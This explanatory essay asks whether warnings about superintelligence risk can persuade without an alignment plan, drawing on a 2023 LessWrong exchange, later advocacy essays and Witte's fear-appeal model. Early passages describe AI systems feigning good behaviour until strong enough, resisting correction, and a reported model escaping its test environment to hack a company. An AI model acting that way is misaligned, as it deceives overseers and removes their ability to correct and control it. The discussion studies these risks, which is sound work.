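# Whether AI Risk Can Be Communicated Persuasively Before an Alignment Plan Exists

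## What the claim says and where it came from

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Much of the interest in it comes from worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers think that building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Since 2023, many of them have tried to convince the public and governments of the danger. They have also argued with one another about whether anyone can do this persuasively without an alignment plan, which is a worked-out technical method for making superhuman AI safe, with reasons to expect it to work.

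The field's vocabulary also makes AI risk harder to communicate. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide for talking to outsiders, suggests "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment" and "human extinction" instead of "existential risk".

The case for catastrophe starts with how developers train modern AI systems. They adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and part of the score comes from people or other AI systems that judge the answers. This selects for behavior that looks good to the judge. A system might behave well because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because good behavior happens to serve some other aim during training, and the developers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Supervisors catch many of a system's mistakes while it is weaker than they are,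 but fewer once its work is too complicated for any human to check. Almost any long-term aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong aim would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

People who work on this risk full time disagree about how likely it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies and countries keep racing. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he cites the speed of progress, how little anyone would understand the new systems, and the difficulty of checking work that no human can follow. The interview also covers a case from that year in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. Rohin Shah, who heads alignment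 work at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he expected researchers to see problems coming and work on them step by step. He still saw some risk at the point where AI systems first become powerful enough to take over, since good behavior before that point might not continue after it.

For years, only a small group discussed the argument. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 impressed people who followed AI and hardly anyone else. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, millions of people could see for themselves what the researchers had been talking about. Open letters, sympathetic newspaper articles and British government funding for safety research followed. But the public started listening before the people warning about AI had a solution. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an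 essay from the same period, called alignment research "very much not on track" but insisted that the problem was solvable.

### The 2023 exchange

In July 2023, a reader with the handle Ras1513 posted *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* on LessWrong, the forum that carried much of the early writing on alignment. Ras1513 had read the site for at least ten years, mostly watching the alignment conversation "float by" on the assumption that top people were working on it. Now the forum was filling with posts about how to convince the rest of the world, and Ras1513 complained that they seemed ten or fifteen years late.

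The post criticized the lack of preparation for persuading policymakers and the wider public, not technical research or outreach to experts in neighboring fields. The questioner argued that between 2010 and 2020 somebody could have trained spokespeople, written material for every level of education, drafted answers to predictable headlines, paid for policy advocates and even made bumper stickers. Twenty years would have been long enough to train a generation of sympathizers and place them in government posts. A footnote cited the Federalist Society, the network of American conservative lawyers, as a precedent. After the first replies, the questioner added a note at the top granting that much of this was obvious only in hindsight.

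One commenter answered that there had been nothing to prepare. The commenter wrote that convincing people about the dangers "isn't enough" because the important thing is to get them to take beneficial actions, and nobody can communicate a good plan for tackling AI risk because nobody has one. The commenter then stated the claim most compactly: "Without a good plan any communication is going to be hard and feel bad."

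That answer contains two claims, and the first makes the second seem better supported than it is. The first is that nobody can communicate a plan that does not exist, which is true by definition. The second is that any communication will therefore go badly, which is a prediction about how listeners will react and could easily be wrong. The prediction is also fairly mild, since "hard" does not mean impossible and "feel bad" could describe the speaker as well as the audience.

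Ras1513 did not accept this, replying that lacking a plan to solve AI risk is different from having nothing useful to do. To Ras1513, the commenter seemed to be reasoning from "we do not know the perfect thing" to "we cannot do anything". Ras1513 suggested measures that would only delay the risk. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment long before it was fashionable, could have set up a policy group in Washington to be ready when politicians took an interest. That group could now be pushing to regulate all training runs, the huge computing jobs that produce new models, or the production of the chips they run on. Ras1513 conceded that neither step would remove the existential risk, but said both would probably delay it and suggested that a delay was worth asking for.

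The commenter gave three reasons. First, action can backfire, as it did when people carried out the plan to create OpenAI and sped AI up. Second, it is hard to convince people without a plan that leads to a desirable outcome, and delaying humanity's death by a year or two is still "not a very desirable outcome". Third, politics undermines clear thinking, which MIRI and its sister organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, had thought the problem most needed.

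The point about OpenAI has held up well. *What just happened?*, a later retrospective on the field, describes the alignment community's plan as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities", meaning that safety research should progress faster than AI capabilities. It argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance capabilities, and helped the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety. This is a reason to be careful about acting without a good plan, but it isn't evidence about whether the public would listen to a warning. The point about politics likewise explains why MIRI stayed away from persuasion, but is little evidence of how persuasion would have gone. MIRI later changed its mind, and in its 2024 communications strategy it rejected advice to hoard credibility and stay within the range of respectable opinion, and chose to state its views in public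 as plainly as it could.

The real disagreement is about delay, whose value depends on what happens during the extra time. In the commenter's version, humanity gains only a year or two and then dies anyway. People might still want that time, since patients pay a lot for treatments that extend their lives by less. The questioner's version makes most sense if somebody uses the time to find a technical method or negotiate a treaty, in which case the delay is the first stage of an unfinished plan. Neither of them said how likely that was.

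Another reply in the thread helps to explain why the two valued the same measure so differently. Its writer had spent about a year and a half in Washington and knew ten or twenty people there who worked on AI policy full time. According to the writer, they tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5% and 10%, while estimates of 30% or more were common on LessWrong. Someone who puts the chance at 5% expects a future without extinction, where export controls and ordinary regulation may do some good, and will happily ask for them, but someone who puts it at 90% will want to know whether a measure would prevent extinction.

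Another respondent asked whether the ending the questioner had in mind was to stop dangerous superhuman AI so that a safe kind could come later, or to ban superhuman AI forever. The respondent called the second option "a lot simpler". It is simpler for the purpose of persuasion, because a permanent ban needs no alignment plan if nobody is building superhuman AI.

### Other explanations in the thread

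Many people thought the question rested on a mistake. One commenter said public communication had gone "pretty dang well" since ChatGPT: AI existential risk had become a semi-respectable concern, well-known people were signing statements about it, polls showed a responsive public, and the British government was paying for research. The commenter acknowledged that someone who thinks only strict international treaties can prevent disaster would call the same record a failure.

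Others said that early preparation would have been wasted. They argued that it was unclear in advance which policies advocates would want or which objections they would face, so a communication plan written in 2015 "would go stale every couple of years". They added that for fifteen years the economy and health care had mattered far more to the average person than AI did, and nothing suggested that this would change so abruptly. A researcher who had chosen to work at an industry lab drew a different lesson from the surprise. This researcher had assumed that the community's requests would grow bolder gradually as more people were persuaded, and would have wanted "huge asks" ready beforehand had they foreseen how suddenly attention would arrive. The two views can be reconciled, because a big, simple request goes out of date more slowly than the details of a bill, if at all, and someone could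 have prepared one early.

There were also more mundane explanations. One participant recalled that in the early 2000s, people expected some bright individual to build AI in a basement, since insight seemed to matter more than money. The questioner, who had not known this, immediately agreed that public policy was the wrong place to look if "basement guy" was the one to worry about. The field was also tiny. Someone who had been at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute around 2019 remembered an early effort to test ways of talking to the public about existential risk, which made no progress because there were too few people to work on it. The institute had dozens of similar topics, each of which deserved its own organization but got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

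Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and posts as Dan H, had already anticipated a surge of interest in AI in 2022 and moved from technical work to outreach. Hendrycks ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, began a textbook, and held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. The paper argues that natural selection will favor AI systems over humans. Hendrycks mentioned that this story "polls much better" than the usual one about a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. Another reader asked for the polling numbers, a fair request because almost everything else in the thread, including the claim about plans, rested on the writers' impressions of how people react.

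### Four kinds of plan and three purposes

The commenter never said what would count as a plan, and people in this debate use the word for at least four things. An alignment plan is the technical method. A policy plan is a set of laws, agreements and institutions meant to reduce the danger, whether or not anyone has solved the technical problem. Kokotajlo's "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China to buy time, is an example. A demand is a single action that advocates ask of governments, companies or citizens, such as a pause, a prohibition or the questioner's idea of regulating chip production. A positive vision is a description of a future with AI that people would want to reach.

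It also matters what the plan is needed for. Someone may need it in order to believe that the danger is real. Or they may believe it already and still rank it below rent and hospitals, in which case the missing thing is salience, an issue's place among the things a person cares about. Or they may believe it, care about it, and support no particular action. Crossing the four kinds of plan with the three purposes gives twelve different claims:

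| Without this kind of plan... | Belief | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment plan | people will doubt that superhuman AI is dangerous | they will treat the danger as hopeless and think about something else | they will not back measures that stop short of a technical solution |
| Policy plan | they will take the warning for science fiction | politicians will leave it off the agenda | lawmakers will have no program to enact |
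| Demand | they will suspect that the speaker does not mean it | they will worry briefly and move on | they will have nothing to sign, vote for or refuse |
| Positive vision | they will dismiss the speaker as a pessimist | they will prefer causes with a happier ending | they will not give up the benefits of AI for a mere absence of disaster |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The claim about demands and action, in the third row, is close to a truism, because nobody can vote for a measure that nobody has named. The claim about alignment plans and belief, at the top left, looks doubtful, because people believe in diseases that have no cure. Ras1513 thought the belief was mostly there already, because nearly everyone Ras1513 talked to outside the field found it obvious, from films like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, that nobody should build a godlike AI. That is only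 one person's acquaintances, but it shows how someone could reject the claim in one column and accept it in another.

Advocates disagree about whether the main difficulty is getting people to believe in the risk or getting them to act on it. *Please help us communicate AI xrisk. It could save the world*, another appeal on LessWrong, treats belief as the obstacle. It argues that if roughly half the public and the elite wholeheartedly believed that AI could cause human extinction, they would probably accept costly regulation, and a deal between the United States and China would be within reach. On that view, the lack of a technical solution is no great handicap. The campaign group PauseAI is less sure that action follows from belief. Its *Communication strategy* warns volunteers that many people who hear about the danger feel dread, "and that makes us not act", and tells them to stress that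 the case is not lost. PauseAI wants to give people hope, which might come from an alignment plan but might also come from a demand that looks winnable.

The 2023 commenter's column is easy to identify. By writing that convincing people of the danger isn't enough, the commenter conceded, at least for the sake of argument, that people can be convinced, and located the difficulty in getting them to act. The row takes more interpretation. It cannot be the demand, because the questioner offered two demands and the commenter rejected both on the grounds that they would only delay death. A policy plan might have qualified if it led somewhere good, but the commenter did not mention one. The most natural reading is the alignment plan, with some of the positive vision included, since the commenter kept returning to the word "desirable". On this reading, the claim is that people will not support action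 against AI risk until someone can show them a way to reach safety. Widespread support for a pause among people who know that nobody has a technical solution would count heavily against that claim, but a poll showing that most people believe the warnings would not refute it.

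## The arguments AI safety writers have made on each side

The commenter in the 2023 exchange predicted that communicating AI risk without a plan would go badly, but only outlined the reasons. AI safety writers have since developed those reasons, and others have responded. They often misunderstand one another because they mean different things by "a plan".

### Why a plan might have to come first

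The simplest argument starts from the near-truism that nobody can act on a warning that suggests no action. Such a warning may frighten people, but it won't achieve what the speaker wanted.

Alarming the public may have results that AI safety advocates do not want. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which appeared after a violent attack that AI safety organizations condemned, suggests that the attack may have been foreseeable. It says that a technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into politics. Nobody knows whether a coalition would have drawn in this particular attacker, but frightened people with nothing useful to do may do something harmful. The article also describes some of the movement's demands as too hedged to rally many people, such as the demand that chief executives commit to a pause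 if everyone else does.

Campaigners who put the warning first mostly accept the argument about action. One of them, Gabriel Alfour, designed the lawmaker campaign of ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. His *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) describes four steps: get people's attention, inform them, get them to care, and get them to act. He thinks getting people to care takes almost no work, but that getting them to act is one of the bottlenecks. A single legislator has little power, so the campaigners have to find something for each one to do.

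A commenter on Alfour's essay posted the statement that ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign. It begins with the warning about extinction, offers a little positive vision by saying that specialized AI is good for growth and public services, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't include a method for aligning AI.

The argument about action is sound, but it shows only that advocates need a demand. "Do not build this" also calls for action, and a government can enforce it without knowing how to build the thing safely. The demand needn't be final either. A reader of Leicht, an AI policy writer who doubts that anyone should deliberately organize a popular AI safety movement, pointed to Brexit. Less than a decade after the vote, much the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader, who argued that elites had thwarted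 it. The reader could imagine the goals of a movement to pause AI expanding in the same way. This is plausible, though people who want one specific treaty may be unhappy in such a movement.

Someone could grant all this and still expect the demand to lose. AI companies promise cures, growth and cheap services, while the person giving the warning promises, at best, that nothing terrible will happen. If people compare futures instead of just rating dangers, they need a positive vision of the future. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares quotes two politicians who fit this picture, since both talked about what the country stood to lose from regulation. Senator Ted Cruz objected that it would set the United States behind China in the race to lead AI innovation, and J.D. Vance objected that it would keep out new companies that could power American growth.

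The problem is worse if the safe future itself looks unpleasant. One reader of Alfour's essay found the arguments for catastrophe "quite solid and believable" but feared the controls needed to stop AI thoroughly, which would cover hardware, software and possibly private life, at a time when the reader trusted governments less and less. The reader accepted that this path was probably the least bad one but couldn't feel enthusiastic about it. More evidence of danger would not help much, because this reader is already convinced of it.

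Advocates have two replies. One is to narrow the demand, as ControlAI's statement does by praising specialized AI and objecting only to superintelligence. This works well for people who want better medicine but less well for people who want everything the companies say superintelligence will bring. The other reply is that anger often drives politics, so a campaign can do without an attractive alternative. A commenter on *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), wrote "You even have a bad guy" and called public hostility to AI close to the best situation an advocate could have.

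The commenter's example was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had passed an AI safety law and ran for higher office as an opponent of "tech oligarchs". By the commenter's account, the AI industry attacked Bores openly, and he lost by four points when people had earlier expected him to lose by ten or fifteen. A smaller defeat in one race is weak evidence, but it suggests that voters can want something stopped without having an idea of what comes afterwards.

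The main concern in these arguments is that a warning without a plan will be wasted, but it could also speed up the race to build AI. The warning is that AI will be immensely powerful, perhaps soon, and that careless development endangers everybody, including the developers. Almost anyone can grasp the first part, but the second takes longer to explain because it depends on how developers train these systems and why good behavior in a test may not last. A minister who absorbs only the first part learns that a decisive technology is coming and that another country might get it first, and the obvious response is to fund it.

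Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, warns that "You might just talk to the wrong person at the wrong time" and do net harm. His remarks appear in *Quotes*, a compilation on how AI safety work can backfire. He also worries about the wrong humans taking over the world, and thinks measures against an AI takeover can increase that danger.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists have already accelerated the technology they fear. Landau-Taylor says they inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading companies by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful, and are now persuading Western governments of the same thing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it "pessimization" when a group brings about the opposite of its goal, and thinks activists are especially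 prone to it. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, recommends dropping the concept and looking at the ordinary causes of each failure.

If warnings about AI make listeners want to build it first because they understood only that it would be powerful, the remedy is to explain that an uncontrolled AI would be as dangerous to its builder as to anyone else. A listener who understands this has much less reason to want to be first, whether or not anybody has an alignment plan. Telling people how powerful AI could be also does less damage than it used to, since AI companies now say openly that they are trying to surpass humans in every area, and governments don't need activists to tell them.

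Even a complete explanation might not stop the race, however. Soares mentions an interview in which Vance, who had recently read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that China might not pause, which could leave Americans enslaved to AI under Chinese control. Soares was pleased that Vance was taking the real problem seriously, though some of Soares's friends thought the answer was a bad sign.

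Vance hesitated because he lacked assurance about China. A deal that both countries could verify would resolve that concern. A technical method for aligning AI would resolve it only partly, since he would still worry about who controlled the aligned system. So for listeners like Vance, the argument about racing is a good reason to have a policy plan ready, or at least the outline of one.

### Why the warning might come first

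Alfour's main claim is that most politicians and citizens have never heard the warning, so they haven't rejected it. Alfour argues that people can't act on a danger they don't know about, but will care once they are told because they want to stay alive, so advocates should spend their effort on telling them. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". The newspaper reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, mostly on persuading elite institutions. ControlAI's YouTube channel drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million.

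Segerie, whose job involves meeting European officials, thinks elite institutions have heard little about catastrophic risk either. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about it. He says at least a third of those he has met in international forums did not know that serious people were worried. These are one person's impressions, and Segerie warns readers to discount them because his think tank does this kind of outreach.

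Segerie also tried to measure how little people discuss the danger of AI takeover. Among 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, he found the word "takeover" in one and "superintelligence" in fifteen. A commenter objected that people can discuss the danger in other words, checked every submission with an AI model, and found that 108 of them, about 7%, raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie then reviewed 64 submissions that his own tool had flagged and counted about nine that discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. His first count understated how often the danger came up, but the corrected one is still low for a consultation about governing AI.

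Public indifference is the most obvious evidence that warnings fail without a plan, but it supports that claim only if the warnings reached people. Even if they didn't, it doesn't follow that people who do hear the warning will act, and Alfour's case is weakest where he calls persuasion "literally the easiest step". A commenter replied that lawmakers might sign a vague statement after a short briefing, but will not vote for a law that stops companies from making a lot of money unless they accept the worldview behind it.

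Alfour answered that he wants a sequence of public commitments, each harder than the last, and that a clearer definition of a "real" action would help him design it. More than a hundred British lawmakers have taken an early step by signing, but their signatures don't show whether they would take a harder one, which is what the commenter was asking.

Segerie thinks persuasion is hard. He cites research by Broockman and Kalla on deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, personal conversations on people's doorsteps. Ten minutes of conversation moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly from somewhat opposed to slightly less opposed. Segerie infers that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing by itself, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. The comparison is loose, because canvassers usually talk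 to people who have already made up their minds, while an official who has never heard of loss of control may change their view more. Segerie proposes more conversations and doesn't say they should wait for a solution to alignment.

His essay is better known for arguing that companies and governments could reduce the danger with measures that experts have recommended for years. In his view, they haven't done so mostly because decision-makers don't understand the problem, so an extra hour of work does more good in advocacy than in research.

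Segerie quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who used to think solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights and now thinks "we just really know a list of 40 things" that would remove much of the problem. Shlegeris has become more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or willingness to do. Segerie's other example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check that nobody is buying the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Experts have long asked for it, it costs relatively little, and the American government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it is still not mandatory.

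DNA screening is the most useful example for the question about plans, because it meets nearly every condition the plan-first side could set. It is concrete and cheap, and it leads to an outcome almost everybody wants, yet it has gone years without being put into effect. So a good plan is not enough to produce action. The example doesn't show that action can happen without a plan, and DNA orders can be screened without first aligning superhuman AI.

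The rest of the evidence is more mixed than Segerie's title suggests. He cites SaferAI, an organization that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its highest score was 35%, for Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. The gap supports Segerie, since companies are leaving known measures unused. But the 59% score suggests that the industry's current practices would still fall well short if every company followed them.

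Several commenters made a similar point about the list of 40 things, and one recalled that Shlegeris had meant AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. Segerie grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that current methods may fail, but he answers that mandatory testing and incident reports are how people would find out if they do. He calls it "a bit of a luxury problem" to debate the highest standard of safety while practice is so far from the minimum.

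He also has estimates of what political effort might achieve. They come from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who tentatively put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, and about 7% under a strong, well-enforced international agreement that includes a slowdown. Greenblatt later revised the second figure to about 19%. These are one person's guesses, but even on the revised one, an agreement would cut the risk by more than half, partly by giving researchers time to find the technical solution that nobody has when it begins. Greenblatt's estimates imply that delay would often change the outcome, whereas the 2023 commenter had dismissed it as adding only a year or two before the same one.

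One reader suggested to Segerie that policy change works as the economist Milton Friedman described it, with plans becoming useful mainly after a shock. Another said that lawmakers should not legislate on hypotheticals and that effective regulation would come only after something had gone wrong. If they are right, it makes sense to write a good plan and wait. Segerie agreed that it helps to have ideas ready in advance, but said that in a crisis officials turn to plans that already have champions and come from people they already trust. An advocate who stays silent until the disaster will have neither the champions nor the trust. On this view, the plan and the warning have to be ready at the same time, and the warning takes longer because it depends on building trust.

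Soares argues for speaking plainly. He says listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites them to treat the belief as shameful. He says they also notice when the request doesn't fit the warning. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to ask for strong regulation. He writes that people who really believed everyone was going to die would have little reason to ask for annual reports, so the request looks almost suspicious.

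One of the bill's drafters drew the opposite lesson, that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares pointed to Cruz and Vance, who talked as if regulators were burdening an ordinary industry and had apparently never understood that anyone was talking about extinction. He admits that he and the drafter each found support for what they already thought, so the episode doesn't show who is right. If Soares is right, what advocates demand affects what people believe as well as what they do, and a small demand can be worse than none. That would count against the modest, delaying measures that Ras1513 wanted to have ready in Washington, unless advocates present them as the start of something bigger.

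Soares's evidence that plain speech works comes from dinners and a book. At one dinner with an elected official, the most alarming thing the other guests would say was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

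Soares acknowledges that the endorsements were filtered. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had agreed to do so in public. That last fact is awkward for him, because it suggests that a politician can believe the warning and still not act on it. The SB 1047 drafter was impressed by the endorsements but cautioned that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

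Other people's anecdotes support the opposite view. A commenter on Segerie's essay with experience of Washington could not name anyone who had convinced a political operator of the full story of self-improving superintelligence and extinction, but had convinced someone by describing a terrorist cell that uses AI to make a virus. Segerie has tried both approaches. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, and he now thinks this was a mistake. One reader imagined a government staffer visiting the site after a briefing and concluding that CeSIA would obviously have mentioned the danger of extinction if it were real.

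There is also a moral argument for plain speech. Alfour says many people consider it dishonest for someone who works on AI policy and believes in the risk of extinction not to make that belief abundantly clear. Someone who accepts this should speak up even if they expect nobody to listen, and should be equally frank that no alignment plan exists.

### Who owes the plan

All of this assumes that the people giving the warning should have a plan. Many of them would say that duty belongs to the companies trying to build superintelligence, because anyone who exposes other people to grave danger owes them good evidence of safety, and these companies are exposing everybody. On this view, a critic who points out that the companies have no plan has done enough. Similarly, drug regulators require the manufacturer to run trials, but they don't require a doctor who doubts the results to invent a better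 drug.

The Center for Existential Safety applied this principle in its submission to the United Nations, which a commenter quoted under Segerie's essay. The submission called for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. Under this proposal, an alignment plan is required to end the ban but not to warn about the risk.

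People who build AI see the burden differently. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They say they want to engage but find "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. It is reasonable to ask people who want to stop a potentially very beneficial technology for a clear argument. But critics could meet this request by making a better case that the danger is real, without proposing a solution.

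The complaint about unity also expects too much agreement from a large group. One commenter on a copy of Landau-Taylor's essay doubted that a single safety plan was possible or desirable when so much is uncertain and more and more people are reacting to AI in their own ways.

Convincing people that AI companies owe the public an alignment plan would not persuade them to act. A voter can agree that the companies should have solved the problem and still ask what to do now, so advocates would still need a demand. The argument can still help persuade officials, who Segerie finds tend to assume that the people building AI must know how to make it safe. The companies have never claimed to know how to align superintelligence and have publicly called the problem unsolved. Telling officials this may change their minds more than another description of catastrophe.

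One of his commenters suggested similarly telling people who worry about racist AI that the companies could not reliably fix it even if they wanted to, and that they want to put it in every computer system on the planet.

It is very odd to require an alignment plan before anyone gives a warning, because the absence of a plan is one of the main reasons for the warning. If advocates waited until researchers found a reliable method, they would still have to make sure that everyone used it, but they could no longer say that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, which is the most alarming part of their message.

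### Whether the requirement is circular

A related objection is that requiring a plan first is self-defeating. Finding a plan takes researchers, money and time, and perhaps regulation to slow the companies down. Governments will provide these only if enough people are worried, so if people won't worry until they have seen a plan, there won't be one.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that advocates must shift opinion before they can pass useful policy. Even SB 1047 provoked enough opposition to sink it, so the most ingenious policy that could pass under present conditions would, it says, do as much good as a spiderweb in front of a Boeing 747. On the technical side, Segerie argues that some of the knowledge a plan needs may only become available after lawmakers act. Independent tests, incident reports and disclosures about training could show researchers whether current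 safety methods are failing, but companies have little reason to volunteer data that might justify restrictions on them.

If only public concern can produce an alignment plan, then "wait until you have a plan" is bad advice, because waiting would never produce one. But this does not refute the prediction that "people won't listen until you have a plan." It would be terrible if the public demanded a plan that only public concern could produce, but the prediction could still be true. To refute it, someone has to find people who listened without a plan.

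Concern and planning can also grow gradually, even if each depends on the other. A few concerned people can fund a little research, and its results can worry more people. Something like this has already happened. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI risk without waiting for the public to become concerned. This money paid for the training of people who now work in companies, universities and governments.

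The objection, then, only partly applies to an alignment plan. A small group of convinced donors and companies can pay for research, but they can't easily delay superintelligence. If the technical problem takes longer to solve than superintelligence takes to build, a delay will be necessary, and that probably requires governments and a worried public. The objection therefore doesn't apply for someone who expects researchers to finish in time, but someone who expects them to need decades should find it very strong.

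A policy plan is different because it takes little effort to write. A handful of people can draft a treaty or describe a deal between the United States and China, even when the public isn't paying attention. Putting the plan into force does need political support, but hardly anyone says that advocates must have a working treaty before they speak publicly. Segerie thinks Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's Plan A treats political will as fixed, when advocates can try to increase it. His criticism is a reason to campaign for the plan once it exists, but not a reason to delay writing it.

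The objection doesn't apply to demands. Advocates can decide what to ask for by thinking and arguing with their allies, so those who still have no answer can't blame the public's lack of concern. Positive visions are just as easy to write, but some are more believable than others. A vision of a superintelligence that cures every disease and does what people want depends on someone having solved alignment, and a skeptical listener will ask how. A future with excellent specialized AI and no superintelligence doesn't depend on that, though it does require a way to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

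## What theories of fear and of policymaking predict

AI safety writers on both sides argue mostly from their own experience of talking to people. Health researchers and political scientists have thought for much longer about how people respond to warnings, and some of their theories make fairly definite predictions about warnings without a plan.

### Fear with and without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. By the early 1990s, researchers had found that scarier messages persuaded more people in many studies but backfired in others. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain these conflicting results. Witte (1995) applied the model to environmental and technological dangers in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*.

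According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing, so even a good plan achieves little. Witte's example is radon, a natural gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, American health officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, and fixing the problem offended no industry, but the public hardly responded because most people didn't think radon was a serious danger to them.

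If the threat does seem serious, the person becomes frightened and appraises efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. Someone who learns that they are at risk of skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will probably start wearing it, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who thinks it's too late for sunscreen sees no way to reduce the danger, so they reduce the fear instead, by refusing to think about skin cancer, denying the risk, or getting angry at whoever is trying to scare them. Witte calls this fear control. Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or the fear.

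If a message contains nothing about efficacy, people fall back on past experience and what they already believe. A warning about AI without a plan therefore doesn't necessarily leave its audience feeling helpless. People may supply the missing remedy themselves if they think governments can stop dangerous technologies when they want to, but not if they think nobody can ever stop a technology.

Fear control takes over at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People who are very confident in the remedy never reach this point, so a scarier message only makes them more willing to act. People with no confidence reach it immediately. For people in between, making the message scarier helps up to the critical point and then suddenly hurts, which is how the model explains the conflicting studies.

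The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) contrasts Witte's balancing rule with the view that people multiply threat by efficacy, so that motivation is zero if either is zero. Suppose someone rates a threat at 8 out of 10 and the remedy at 3, and a more vivid message raises the threat rating to 10. On the multiplying view, their motivation rises from 24 to 30. On Witte's view, they become more likely to look away, because the threat now outweighs the remedy by 7 instead of 5. An advocate with a weak remedy should therefore make the warning more vivid if people multiply, but should improve the remedy first if Witte is right. Both theories predict that people won't act if they think nothing can help.

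### A worked example

Witte turned the weighing of threat against efficacy into a score, which she called the discriminating value:

**discriminating value = standardized efficacy − standardized threat**

A researcher standardizes someone's answers by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from that average. This puts both measures on the same scale. A positive score predicts danger control and a negative score predicts fear control.

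In her own example, Witte subtracts the threat total from the efficacy total without standardizing them first. One person answers four questions about the threat of AIDS and four about condoms, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The threat answers total 22 and the efficacy answers total 7, so the score is −15. Another person has the same threat total but more faith in condoms, with an efficacy total of 23, and scores +1.

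The same arithmetic can describe three people who read a warning that superintelligence may cause human extinction. In this invented example, the average reader in a survey scores 16 for threat and 14 for efficacy, with a standard deviation of 4 for both. One reader gets only the warning. The other two also get a demand for an international prohibition on superintelligence, with an explanation of how inspectors could enforce it and what a voter can do to help. One of them finds the demand convincing, while the other is sure that some country would cheat.

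| What the reader gets | Threat | Efficacy | Standardized threat | Standardized efficacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 22 | 8 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Warning and a demand the reader believes in | 22 | 22 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Warning and a demand the reader thinks futile | 22 | 12 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

All three readers are equally frightened, but the model predicts that only the one who believes the demand would work will support it. The reader who thinks it futile is hardly better off than the one who got no demand. Advocates can't assume that people will believe in a remedy because a message includes one. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* (Sun, Wang and Jiang, 2021) reports an experiment in which messages with a remedy did not raise perceived efficacy.

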